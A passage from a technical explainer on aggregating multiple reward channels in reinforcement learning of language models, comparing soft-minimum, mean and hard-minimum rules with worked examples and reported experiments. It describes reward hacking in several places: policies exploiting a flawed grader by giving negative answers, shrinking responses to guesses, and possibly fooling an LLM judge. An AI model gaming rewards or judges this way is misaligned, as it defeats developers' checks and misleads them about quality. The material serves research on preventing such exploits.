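*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes GRPO's relative robustness to this dilution of extreme rewards. With exploitable rewards, a 2-billion-parameter model reached high reward more slowly under GRPO than under RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the spread. But dilution is probably not the whole explanation, because DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does divide by the spread, was about as vulnerable as RLOO at that size. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO was comparable to GRPO.

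If every response in a group exploits a channel equally, they all have a Z-score of 0 on it. The channel then cannot affect their order, so training stops reinforcing the exploit but does nothing to remove it. The responses also all have a Z-score of 0 on a channel where every one of them fails, so one of them can exploit another channel without lowering its score on the failed one. Suppose that none of 16 responses to a hard problem is correct, and one of them exploits a second channel. Its Z-scores are 0 and 3.75, which give a soft minimum of 0.67 at k = 1, while the others score −0.13.

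#### When most of the group exploits the channel

A more serious problem arises when most of the responses exploit a channel and a few do not. The honest responses are then unusually bad on that channel, so it becomes their bottleneck. Take a group of 16 in which honest responses fail the exploited channel and pass two others, with raw scores of [0,1,1], while exploiting responses have [1,0,0]. Standardising gives the following results at k = 1:

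| Exploiting responses | Mean, honest | Mean, exploiting | Soft minimum, honest | Soft minimum, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.08 | −1.25 | 0.05 | −3.34 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| 11 of 16 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| 15 of 16 | 1.25 | −0.08 | −2.65 | −0.11 |

The honest responses always score higher than the exploiting ones under the mean. Under the soft minimum, they score much higher while the exploit is rare, but the order reverses once 11 of the 16 responses exploit the channel. When only one honest response is left, its Z-scores are −3.75, 3.75 and 3.75, and the two high scores hardly offset the low one. On the raw scores, the soft minimum would always put the honest response ahead, by 0.547 to 0.237, so standardising causes the reversal. In this example, the soft minimum works well against a new exploit but reinforces one that is already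 common.

#### Normalising the advantages

The final normalisation over the batch keeps the responses in the same order, so an exploit that scored below an honest response still does. But it does not preserve the size of the cap, because dividing by a small spread enlarges every difference. In the example with no correct answers, the exploit scores 0.67 and the rest −0.13 under the soft minimum, compared with 1.88 and −0.13 under the mean. If the whole batch consisted of such groups, normalising would turn both pairs into the same advantages, so the exploit would gain as much under the soft minimum as under the mean.

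### How often the honest attempt succeeds

The cap compares finished responses, but a policy learns from average results, and an exploit is often more reliable than an honest attempt. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards, one for correctness and one that is easy to exploit. The exploit always earns only the easy reward, while an honest attempt earns both with probability p and otherwise earns neither. Under the mean, the honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if p is above 0.5. Under a soft minimum of the raw rewards, p only has to exceed the exploit's combined reward, which is 0.38 at k = 1, 0.28 at k = 2 and 0.07 at k = 10. A soft minimum can therefore favor honest attempts that succeed less than half the time, provided that the successes earn both rewards.

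If honest successes usually earn only the correctness reward, this advantage disappears. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which one behaviour always earns the easy reward and another earns the correctness reward only some of the time. The two behaviours are equally likely to earn both rewards at once. They prove that GRPO ends up choosing the first behaviour from any starting point if it follows its average update at every step. The proof covers every rule for combining rewards that treats them alike, never gives less when one of them rises, and gives more for one success than for none. A soft minimum of raw rewards meets these conditions at any finite k, although Li and colleagues do not discuss it. The hard minimum does not, because it gives nothing for a single success. The proof also does not cover methods that standardise each reward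 before combining them.

### Experiments with a planted exploit

No published experiment appears to have deliberately made one of several rewards exploitable and compared a soft minimum with a mean. Montero and colleagues corrupted a channel with random errors or a harsh judge, but neither gives the policy an exploit to learn.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test, which included the hard minimum. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for any negative answer, to imitate a flawed grader. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

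| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards, averaged | Both rewards, hard minimum | Negative answers under the hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 82% |

(The Llama models had an easier set of problems.) With the average, all four models learned to give negative answers almost every time. The hard minimum prevented this only in the smallest model. On most problems the correct answer was not negative, so a correct response scored lowest on the exploitable channel and the hard minimum gave it no reward. The policy could earn a reward only on the few problems with negative answers, where a habit of giving negative answers presumably helped.

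A soft minimum of the raw rewards would probably have done no better. For any k, it gives a correct positive answer, [1,0], the same score as a wrong negative one, [0,1]. When the true answer is positive, no response can earn both rewards, so every response in the group gets one of two scores. GRPO's standardisation then produces the same advantages as it does for the average.

Standardising each channel first, as Montero and colleagues do, breaks this tie in favour of the more common behaviour. If 15 of 16 responses are wrong and negative and one is correct and positive, every response has a mean Z-score of 0. At k = 1 the soft minimum is −3.06 for the correct response and −0.03 for the others, so training would push the policy away from the correct one. If 15 were correct and positive and one was wrong and negative, training would push the policy away from the exploit just as hard. Li and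 colleagues tested only the mean of the standardised rewards, and both Qwen models ended up giving negative answers almost every time.

They also tested a "soft-AND" rule, which passes each reward through the logarithm of a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) and adds the results. When every reward is either 0 or 1, this is a rescaled sum rather than a soft minimum, so GRPO computes the same advantages as for a plain sum. The soft-AND runs therefore repeat the averaging runs, and they failed in the same way.

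In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with a legitimate one for answers under 200 tokens. Under the hard minimum, both Qwen models' responses shrank to about 9 tokens, which left room only for a guess. The smaller model solved 14% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone. But the share of its responses that were both correct and short, which is what the hard minimum measures, rose from 0.6% to 12.5%. Although the hard minimum gives no credit for brevity alone, the model still learned to guess instead of working through the problems, because guesses satisfied both rewards more often than the untrained model's longer solutions had.

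## What does the temperature do, and how is it chosen?

The temperature T = 1/k is measured in the same units as the scores. If one channel scores T points above another, its weight in the soft minimum is smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. When all the scores are well within T of each other, the channels count about equally and the result is close to the mean. If the lowest score is several T below the rest, it almost entirely determines the result. The name comes from physics, where a cold system is mostly found in its low-energy states and a very hot one is about equally likely to be in any state.

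Papers use either T or k, so "raising the parameter" can have opposite effects. Raising k in Montero and colleagues' formula brings the result closer to the minimum, as does raising α in *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse decision-making. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a "transform temperature" T, which has to be lowered for the same effect. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that researchers also disagree on the parameter's sign. Anyone who copies a value from a paper should check which extreme gives the minimum.

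The *sampling temperature* of a language model is a separate setting from T. It affects which responses the model writes, while T affects how the scores of a finished response combine. The software divides the model's raw score for each possible next token by the sampling temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher value makes the text more varied. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) is about adjusting the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning. In the medical-rubric runs of Montero and colleagues, the sampling temperature stayed at 1.0 while T fell from 2 to 0.5.

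### Why k means nothing without the reward scale

In the channel weights, k only ever appears multiplied by a score. Multiplying every score by c therefore changes the weights in the same way as multiplying k by c. The soft minimum also has a factor of 1/k in front, which accounts for the extra c on the right:

SM_k(cZ) = c × SM_ck(Z)

If we multiply the earlier scores 2, 1 and −1 by 10, the lowest channel has practically all the weight at k = 1, as it did before at k = 10. The soft minimum is −8.90, ten times the earlier value of −0.890 at k = 10. The training algorithm removes the factor c in front when it normalises the advantages, but the change in the weights remains.

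The short wrong answer from the mathematics runs, with rewards [0,1,1], scores 0.547 out of 1 at k = 1. If the developer had marked each channel out of 100 and kept k = 1, the same answer would score 1.1 out of 100. Setting k = 0.01 would restore the original behaviour.

The same identity appears in finance. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) describes a trader who multiplies all her positions by λ. The formula then evaluates her risk as if her risk aversion were also λ times as high, so her risk is not simply λ times as large.

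Standardising the rewards gives k a fixed unit, because one point on any channel is then one standard deviation within the group. But the score for a failure still depends on how many other responses fail. In a group of 16, a response that fails a yes-or-no criterion along with half the group has a Z-score of −0.97 on it, while a response that fails alone has −3.75. If a response fails one criterion alone and another along with half the group, the first failure gets about 16 times the weight of the second at k = 1, and about 260 times at k = 2. With a constant k, the soft minimum therefore becomes sharper as the policy improves and failures become rare.

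Scaling the Z-scores to mark priorities can give a minor channel more influence than intended. If a developer multiplies that channel's Z-scores by 0.3, its negative scores move up towards zero, as intended, but its positive scores move down. A response with a Z-score of 1 on every channel now has 0.3 on the minor one, and the soft minimum gives the most weight to the lowest score. At k = 2, a small improvement on the minor channel, measured before scaling, then counts 1.2 times as much as the same improvement on any other.

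### An opponent who chooses the weights

We can also derive the soft minimum from the opponent described earlier, who chooses the channel weights and is penalised for favouring some channels over others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way for a response whose true reward is uncertain, for instance because several reward models score it differently. The same steps work for channels.

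The opponent picks weights q₁, …, q_M that sum to 1 and wants the weighted score Σⱼ qⱼZⱼ to be as low as possible. If this were free, all the weight would go on the lowest channel and the result would be the hard minimum. So the opponent pays T times the KL divergence between q and equal weights, and minimises

Σⱼ qⱼ Zⱼ + T Σⱼ qⱼ ln(M qⱼ)

The price is zero for equal weights and T ln M for putting everything on one channel.

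At the best choice, moving a little weight from one channel to another cannot lower the total. The derivative with respect to each weight must therefore be the same number, λ:

Zⱼ + T ln(M qⱼ) + T = λ

Solving for qⱼ makes it proportional to exp(−Zⱼ/T). Write C for the average of exp(−Zⱼ/T) over the channels. For the weights to sum to 1,

M qⱼ = exp(−Zⱼ/T) / C

These are exactly the weights wⱼ that came out of the derivative of the soft minimum. Taking logarithms gives ln(M qⱼ) = −Zⱼ/T − ln C, so the price the opponent pays is −Σⱼ qⱼZⱼ − T ln C. Adding the weighted score cancels the first term and leaves

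−T ln C

which is the soft minimum with T in place of 1/k. (The total is a convex function of the weights, so this is the lowest point and not just a flat one.)

For the scores 2, 1 and −1 at T = 1, three of the opponent's options compare as follows.

| Weights on 2, 1 and −1 | Weighted score | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1.000 | 1.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | −0.646 | 0.575 | −0.071 |

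The weights can always be set equal or placed entirely on the worst channel. This is another way to see why the soft minimum is never above the mean score or above the lowest score plus T ln M.

In finance, the result is known as the *entropic risk measure*, and *RASR* defines it in exactly the form of the soft minimum. Hahami and colleagues illustrate it with ten reward models scoring one suspect response. Eight give it a high reward and two flag it. When the opponent's price is high, the result is close to the average and the two dissenters hardly count. As the price falls, the weight moves to them. Scores of 1 for the eight and −1 for the two (made-up numbers) show how quickly:

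| T | Combined weight of the two dissenters | Soft minimum | Mean − variance/(2T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 0.567 | 0.568 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.177 | 0.280 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.839 | −2.600 |

The last column is the mean-minus-variance approximation. With these scores, it drops below the lowest score, −1, when T is under 0.2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify such a value.

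#### Should T equal the KL coefficient?

Hahami and colleagues use one symbol, β, for both the coefficient of the KL penalty in training and the coefficient of the opponent's penalty, called T here. Setting them equal removes a parameter, because the variance penalty then has a coefficient of 1/(2β) and needs no tuning. It also makes the formula match the one for a developer who treats the uncertain reward optimistically, except that the signs are reversed. That optimistic formula comes from a Bayesian derivation, and its β is the one from training.

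Still, nothing in the opponent's problem forces the two to be equal, and Hahami and colleagues say that they tie them for simplicity. How far a policy may drift is a question about the reference model, while the opponent's price depends on how much the developer trusts the scores. A developer could trust the reference model and distrust the judges, or the reverse. The practical difference can be large. Montero and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 in the rubric runs, which would imply k = 25, and 0.001 in the tool-calling runs, which would imply k = 1,000. The settings they selected never go above k = 2. (The comparison is rough, because they normalise the advantages before applying the penalty, which changes the units.)

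#### A budget instead of a price

The opponent could also have a fixed limit on the KL divergence. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey of risk measures, describes the *entropic value-at-risk*, which is the worst average the opponent can reach within that limit. With M channels, a limit of 0 gives the mean, and a limit of ln M gives the hard minimum. A limit of 0.575 gives −0.646 for the example. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives −6.46 with the same weights, so the limit, unlike k, does not need to be adjusted when the reward scale changes.

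The drawback is that the opponent uses the whole budget even when there is little to gain. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 would get the same uneven weights as 2, 1 and −1, although the first three are nearly equal. A soft minimum with a fixed T would weight them almost equally.

### Choosing k by trial

Montero and colleagues chose k by trying eleven settings on the medical rubrics with Qwen2.5-7B. Some runs kept k constant, and others raised it steadily during training. Each run lasted 300 steps, and they tested the model every 50 steps on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical examples with their own grading rubrics. The table shows the best and last of the six scores for each setting, with scores for the mean and the hard minimum for comparison.

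| k | Best score | Score at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean, GDPO) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Hard minimum | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 rising to 2 | 0.214 | 0.132 |
| 0.25 rising to 1 | 0.209 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 rising to 5 | 0.198 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
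| 1 rising to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

A constant k of 5 had the highest peak but lost more than half of it by the end. A schedule that raised k from 0.5 to 2 peaked slightly lower and kept most of its gain. Montero and colleagues cared more about the final score, so they picked this schedule and used it unchanged on the 3B and 14B models.

Each row is a single training run, and the pattern looks noisy. Among the constant settings, the final score falls, rises and falls again as k grows. The schedules from 0.5 to 2 and from 1 to 2 are similar, yet one finished with the best score in the table and the other with zero. Training may be that sensitive to its first steps, but a second run of either schedule might also have ended quite differently. The 95% confidence interval of about ±0.009 on each score accounts for the choice of benchmark questions, but not for differences between repeated training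 runs, in which the policy would write different responses.

Eight of the eleven soft-minimum runs finished above the mean's 0.026, which is weak evidence in favor of intermediate values of k. A schedule ending at k = 2 can still collapse, as the runs also show. They do not establish that 0.5 to 2 is the best schedule, or even that rising schedules beat constant ones. The five rising schedules finished at 0.111 on average and the six constant settings at 0.071, but the first figure drops to 0.088 without the best run.

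Luck probably also contributed to the best schedule's score, since it was the highest of eleven noisy results. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule by that score, on the same benchmark that they use to compare methods. Their later comparison, with five runs per model size, is therefore better evidence for the schedule than the sweep is. For the science rubrics they selected a different schedule, from 1 to 2, the one that ended at zero on the medical rubrics. Either the best k depends on the task, or single runs are too noisy to find it. The sweep over the explicit variance penalty was similarly uneven, but it led them to a coefficient of 1.0 on the medical rubrics, which corresponds to k = 2 in the small-k approximation.

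### Starting near the mean and sharpening later

Changing a setting gradually during training is called *annealing*. Montero and colleagues start with a low k, which keeps the combined reward close to an average, so that the policy can build general ability before the penalty for uneven scores increases. Early in training the policy is usually weak on many channels at once, and a rule that depends mostly on the worst one discards what the policy could learn from the others. For the scores 2, 1 and −1, the weights at k = 0.5 are 0.140, 0.231 and 0.629, so all three channels still affect training. At k = 2 they are 0.002, 0.018 and 0.980.

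Starting with a low k gives weaker protection against early exploits. When all channels start with equal scores, the most that exploiting one of them can add to the combined reward is proportional to 1/k, so it is four times as high at k = 0.5 as at k = 2. In the earlier example, an exploit that scores 3, 0 and 0 gets a higher combined reward than honest behavior that scores 0.5 on every channel until k reaches about 0.69. If k rises evenly from 0.5 to 2 over 300 steps, that takes about 38 steps.

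Sharpening the soft minimum by raising k can make training favour an exploit that has already spread. In the group of 16 where exploiting responses score [1,0,0] and honest ones [0,1,1], standardising the rewards puts the exploiting responses ahead once there are 13 of them at k = 0.5, 11 at k = 1, or 10 at k = 2. With 11 exploiting responses, the honest ones lead at k = 0.5, with a combined score of −0.02 against −0.30, but the exploiting ones lead at k = 2, with −0.47 against −0.89. A schedule that raises k regardless of what the policy has learned could therefore start to reinforce an exploit that training was previously suppressing. It is unknown whether this happened in any of the rubric runs.

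In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) instead adjust the temperature according to the state of training. They work on robots, including one that must search an area quickly while staying out of sight. Their closely related formula has a smoothing parameter μ that acts like T. They argue that a fixed μ is hard to tune in reinforcement learning because the scale of the advantages shifts as the policy changes. If μ is too small, nearly all the feedback comes from the worst objective, and if it is too large, the rule behaves like a weighted sum.

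Their controller lowers μ as training goes on. It also estimates how much the objectives' gradients (the directions in which each objective would change the policy) conflict, and when the conflict is severe, it raises μ again until the conflict eases. To keep μ on a stable scale, they rescale each objective to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest returns seen so far. They tested the controller on robots and simulated control tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work with 17 yes-or-no criteria and a language model.

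### A rule of thumb for the scale of k

Montero and colleagues also offer a way to estimate a sensible size for k from the scores themselves. For small k, the soft minimum is roughly the mean minus (k/2)σ², where σ² is the variance across a response's channels. The true penalty can never exceed the distance from the mean down to the lowest score. Over a whole group the Z-scores average zero, so the size of the lowest score is a reasonable stand-in for that distance. Averaging over responses (written E) and setting the two amounts equal gives

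(k/2) E[σ²] = E|min Z|

k* = 2 E|min Z| / E[σ²]

When k is well below k*, the soft minimum responds to disagreement among all the channels. The small-k formula fails well above k* because it would subtract more than is possible, so the soft minimum must already behave much like the hard minimum there.

The formula adjusts correctly to the reward scale. Doubling every score doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so k* halves and k* times the scores stays the same. However, the formula can be well off for a single response. For the scores 2, 1 and −1, it gives k* = 1.29, but the approximation only falls below the lowest score at k = 2.14. The two values differ because the mean of the scores is 0.667, not zero.

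In the rubric runs that Montero and colleagues analysed, k* settled near 4.4 within the first few steps and stayed there, somewhat above the 3.4 that ten unrelated channels with normally distributed Z-scores would give. At k = 4.4, the lowest channel has nine times the weight of a channel half a point above it. The schedule they chose ends at k = 2, where it has only 2.7 times the weight, so several channels can still contribute.

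They present 4.4 as a guide to the scale of k, not an exact optimum, and a developer could estimate that scale from a short pilot run or the opening steps of training. They did not validate it as a way to select k and say it still needs tests with other group sizes, numbers of channels and degrees of conflict. The sweep gives it mixed support at best, since the closest constant setting, k = 5, had the highest peak but a poor final score.

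### What goes wrong at either end

Lowering k lets exploits raise the score, as they do under the mean. Raising k lowers the cap on that gain, but it also makes each response's score depend on a single channel, including its errors. A one-point error on one of 17 criteria moves the total by 0.06 under the mean, but the same error on the lowest criterion can move it by the full point under the hard minimum.

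Errors in the judge's scores also affect which channel is lowest. Suppose a response is equally good on all 17 criteria, and the scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest score will be about 0.9 below the true value on average. The combined score has a standard deviation of 0.12 under the mean and about 0.27 under the hard minimum, so the hard minimum is more likely to give two equally good responses clearly different advantages. Hahami and colleagues similarly warn that when T is small, a single low score can dominate the average of exponentials. A sharp soft minimum therefore needs accurate judges, and tests with deliberately corrupted scores show how the weight shifts when the judges are inaccurate.

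## What have experiments with several rewards found?

The fullest test of a soft minimum over separate rewards is in the RVPO paper, which Montero and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026 and revised in October. They compared the soft minimum with the mean, the hard minimum and an explicit variance penalty on medical questions, science questions and tool calls. The result was clearest on the medical questions, where the largest model kept most of its benchmark score until the end of training with the soft minimum but lost most of it with the mean.

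### The training loop

At each training step, RVPO goes through five steps for every prompt in the batch:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses.
2. Every reward function scores every response.
3. The algorithm standardises each channel within the group, adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.
4. It drops the channels that do not apply to this prompt.
5. It takes the soft minimum of the remaining Z-scores, using the current value of k.

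The algorithm then normalises these numbers over the whole batch to get the advantages. The update is *clipped*, which limits how far one step can change the probability of a response, and includes a KL penalty.

Step 4 matters when each prompt has its own list of criteria. Suppose a prompt has five criteria, and a response has a Z-score of −2 on one and 0 on the rest. At k = 2, its soft minimum is −1.23. If the software had room for 17 criteria and filled the 12 empty places with zeros, the soft minimum would be −0.71, so the failure would count for much less. A criterion that applies but gets the same verdict for every response stays in at 0 and dilutes the others in the same way.

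GDPO, the hard minimum and the explicit penalty differ from RVPO only in step 5. GDPO takes the mean there, and the explicit penalty takes the mean minus β times the variance across channels, with β = 1 in the main comparison. Differences between the four methods' results should therefore come from the aggregation or from chance. Computing the soft minimum adds less than 1% to the training time.

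### Medical rubrics

In the medical experiment, each prompt had its own rubric of 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response met each one. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. For RVPO, they raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, a schedule they had selected using the 7B model.

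The experiments also included two GRPO baselines. In the "explicit" baseline, the judge marks each criterion separately and the software adds up the weighted marks before standardising. In the "implicit" baseline, the judge gives a single overall score for the whole rubric, so there are no separate channels to combine.

The test scores come from HealthBench, which takes points off for harmful or wrong statements and reports a negative average as zero. The actual average behind a score of 0.000 could therefore be well below zero.

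At 14B, the soft minimum averaged 0.254 at its best checkpoint and 0.217 at the end of training over five runs, a drop of about 15%. GDPO, also over five runs, fell about 80%, from 0.207 to 0.042. Its five final scores add up to only 0.21, and no score can be negative, so at most one of its runs can have finished near the average peak.

The next table gives individual runs from the original experiments, covering all six methods.

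| Method | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score (implicit) | 0.154 | 0.072 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.234 |
| GRPO, weighted sum (explicit) | 0.190 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| GDPO (mean) | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Hard minimum | 0.181 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Explicit variance penalty | 0.184 | 0.011 | 0.227 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
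| Soft minimum | 0.189 | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.236 |

The soft minimum has the highest final score at every size, but its margin depends heavily on the baseline. At 14B it finished only 0.002 above GRPO with one overall score, which is well within the uncertainty from the choice of questions. That baseline also held its peak score at 7B. At the two larger sizes, only methods that split the rubric into separate criteria declined severely, so a developer could avoid most of the problem by not splitting it. The argument for splitting is that it gives the policy more detailed feedback, and Montero and colleagues present the variance penalty as the way to make that feedback usable.

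Other rows show how much a single run depends on luck. As the model grew, the hard minimum finished at 0.124, 0.000 and 0.190, and the explicit penalty at 0.011, 0.178 and 0.163. Montero and colleagues attribute the hard minimum's collapse at 7B to oscillation, because only the worst criterion affects the update and a different criterion becomes the worst each time the policy improves. The same thing should happen at 14B, but the hard minimum held up fairly well there.

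#### Why the last score matters more than the best

*Over-optimisation* means continuing to train on a reward after increasing it has stopped improving the quality it is meant to measure. A policy's final score is a better test than its peak score of whether the training method resists over-optimisation, because the peak may have come before over-optimisation began.

Peak scores are also harder to use in practice, because stopping at the best checkpoint requires an independent test that is more trustworthy than the training reward, and many objectives have no such test. The "best" score is also the highest of six noisy measurements on the benchmark itself, so it overstates every method's performance, especially when a method's scores are erratic. The final score is not selected this way, but step 300 is an arbitrary place to stop, and the soft minimum's score might also have fallen in a longer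 run.

In the 3B runs, the five methods with separate criteria are all between 0.181 and 0.192 at their best checkpoints, and the soft minimum is in the middle. By step 300 they range from 0.011 to 0.147, and the soft minimum is the highest.

#### How strong the medical evidence is

In the May version, Montero and colleagues compared single runs at 14B. The best score was 0.261 for the soft minimum and 0.215 for GDPO, with a p-value below 0.001. With only one run per method, this p-value does not reflect differences between training runs, and neither do the confidence intervals in the sweep of k. The five-run averages are therefore an improvement, and the gap at the best checkpoint is almost the same, at 0.047 instead of 0.046.

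Those five runs still vary widely, and five is a small sample when some runs collapse and others do not. At 7B, some baselines match the soft minimum over the five runs, so its advantage is well supported only against GDPO at 14B. In single runs at 7B, GDPO also did well when its Z-scores used the rubric's own priority weights. It finished at its peak of 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204.

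The tuning also favours the soft minimum, because Montero and colleagues chose its schedule for k on HealthBench itself. The 3B and 14B runs are fairer than the 7B runs in this respect, since they reuse a schedule chosen at another size. Every method used the same learning rate and KL penalty, taken from an earlier framework for training on rubrics. A smaller learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might have prevented GDPO's collapse, but the comparison does not test this.

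It is also uncertain what kind of failure the late decline was. In GDPO's 7B run, every HealthBench axis fell between the best checkpoint and the last. Communication quality, the axis with the highest scores, fell from 0.470 to 0.138, and completeness, the lowest, from 0.111 to 0.000. Constraint neglect should lower scores on the hard qualities but leave the easy ones high, so this looks more like a general breakdown than a trade of one quality for another.

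One possible cause is that the policy learned to fool the judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues saw on medical questions with the same judge and a 7B model from the same Qwen2.5 family. If so, the soft minimum's better final scores could partly reflect its cap on what one exploited criterion can add. Another possible cause is unstable training, which could happen without an exploit. Montero and colleagues measured only neglect and late decline. Having stronger judges regrade the responses on the training rubrics would help separate the two causes, since an exploit would show up as criteria that GPT-4o-mini marks as met but the stronger judges don't.

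### Which qualities improved

HealthBench also scores five aspects of a response separately. The next table compares GDPO with the soft minimum at their best checkpoints, using one run per method at each size.

| Axis | 3B, GDPO | 3B, soft minimum | 7B, GDPO | 7B, soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.470 | 0.451 |
| Instruction following | 0.289 | 0.274 | 0.325 | 0.301 |
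| Accuracy | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Context awareness | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.212 |
| Completeness | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.152 |

The 7B run shows the trade-off expected from a rule that favours the weakest channels. Completeness rose by 0.041 and accuracy by 0.033, while communication quality fell by 0.019 and instruction following by 0.024. At 3B, however, completeness fell and communication quality rose, and at 14B all five axes improved. Montero and colleagues suggest that a larger model has enough capacity to meet the difficult criteria without giving up the easy ones. The three patterns could also be due to chance, because there was only one run at each size.

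It is not obvious why the soft minimum should help completeness in particular. No training channel measures completeness, and a low axis score on HealthBench does not mean a low Z-score in training. Standardising gives the lowest Z-scores to failures that are rare in the group. With 16 responses and k = 2, failing a criterion that all the other responses meet gets about 1,100 times the weight of failing one that only one other response meets. With yes-or-no criteria, the soft minimum therefore mostly penalises failures on criteria the model usually meets, and it barely rewards a first success on a hard one. Completeness may have improved because the model less often left out things it already tended to include.

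### Tool calls

The tool-calling test had only two rewards, one for calling the right functions with the right arguments and one for the correct format. Montero and colleagues followed the recipe Liu and colleagues had used for GDPO, with groups of 4 and about 117 training steps. They kept k at 1 and ran every method five times on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

In the smaller model's training curves, the format score under GRPO hardly improved until about step 25, because the correctness reward dominated the sum. GDPO improved the format earlier but levelled off before reaching full compliance. The soft minimum and the explicit penalty came closer to full compliance, and the five runs differed less from each other.

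A made-up group of four shows how a mean can stall near the end. Suppose three responses have the correct format and equal correctness scores, while the fourth has a better correctness score and a broken format. The Z-scores work out as follows:

| | Correctness | Format | Mean | Soft minimum, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response with the broken format | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.86 |
| Each of the other three | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.12 |

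With the mean, all four responses tie and the policy learns nothing from the group, while the soft minimum pushes the policy away from the broken format. If only one response had the correct format and it scored worst on correctness, the soft minimum would push the policy away from that response just as strongly. The soft minimum should therefore help most once the format is already common, which matches the point where GDPO levelled off.

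Faster format learning did not lead to better tool use. After training, Montero and colleagues tested the models on three categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of function calls. The average accuracies were:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| GDPO | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Explicit variance penalty | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 71.9% | 80.4% |

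The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25. The soft minimum and GDPO are tied at 1.5B and about one standard error apart at 3B. GRPO is probably worse than both at 1.5B, but GDPO's standardisation is enough to remove that difference.

Of the three experiments, this one has the best statistics and the smallest effect. With two rewards from fixed rules, averaging their Z-scores already worked well, and the soft minimum mainly made the last part of the format easier to learn.

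### Science questions

For the science test, Montero and colleagues trained on rubrics for graduate-level science questions and measured accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge. The rubric reward depends on how an answer reads to a judge, while GPQA-Diamond checks only the chosen option, so the test shows whether rubric training carries over to a different kind of task.

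With so few questions, each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.5 percentage points, or 13 questions, and all methods were within that margin. Each method was also run only once. Montero and colleagues point instead to the timing of the peaks. Among the methods with several rewards, only the soft minimum and the explicit penalty scored highest at the last checkpoint. But if accuracy only fluctuated at random, each method would have a one-in-six chance of peaking at the last of its six checkpoints, and at least two of the five methods would do so about 20% of the time. The science runs therefore show no clear harm or benefit.

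### Designing molecules

Gao and colleagues made the same change to GDPO in a very different field. In C-MORAL, a language model has to modify a candidate drug molecule. Some of the molecule's properties fall short of a target and must improve, while the rest must stay close to their current values. The ten tasks involve three to five properties each, such as the ability to enter the brain or the risk of damaging the liver. The properties often conflict, so a model can easily improve one by making another worse.

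Gao and colleagues started from 7-billion-parameter models already trained for this task. They used groups of 4 and a soft minimum with k fixed at 1. They trained a Mistral model in several ways to isolate the effect of the aggregation, and tested it on five tasks with familiar combinations of properties. *Success* in the table means a molecule improved on its targets and kept its other properties. *Strict success* also requires it to keep its core structure. *Similarity* compares the new molecule with the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

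| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean, rescaled scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
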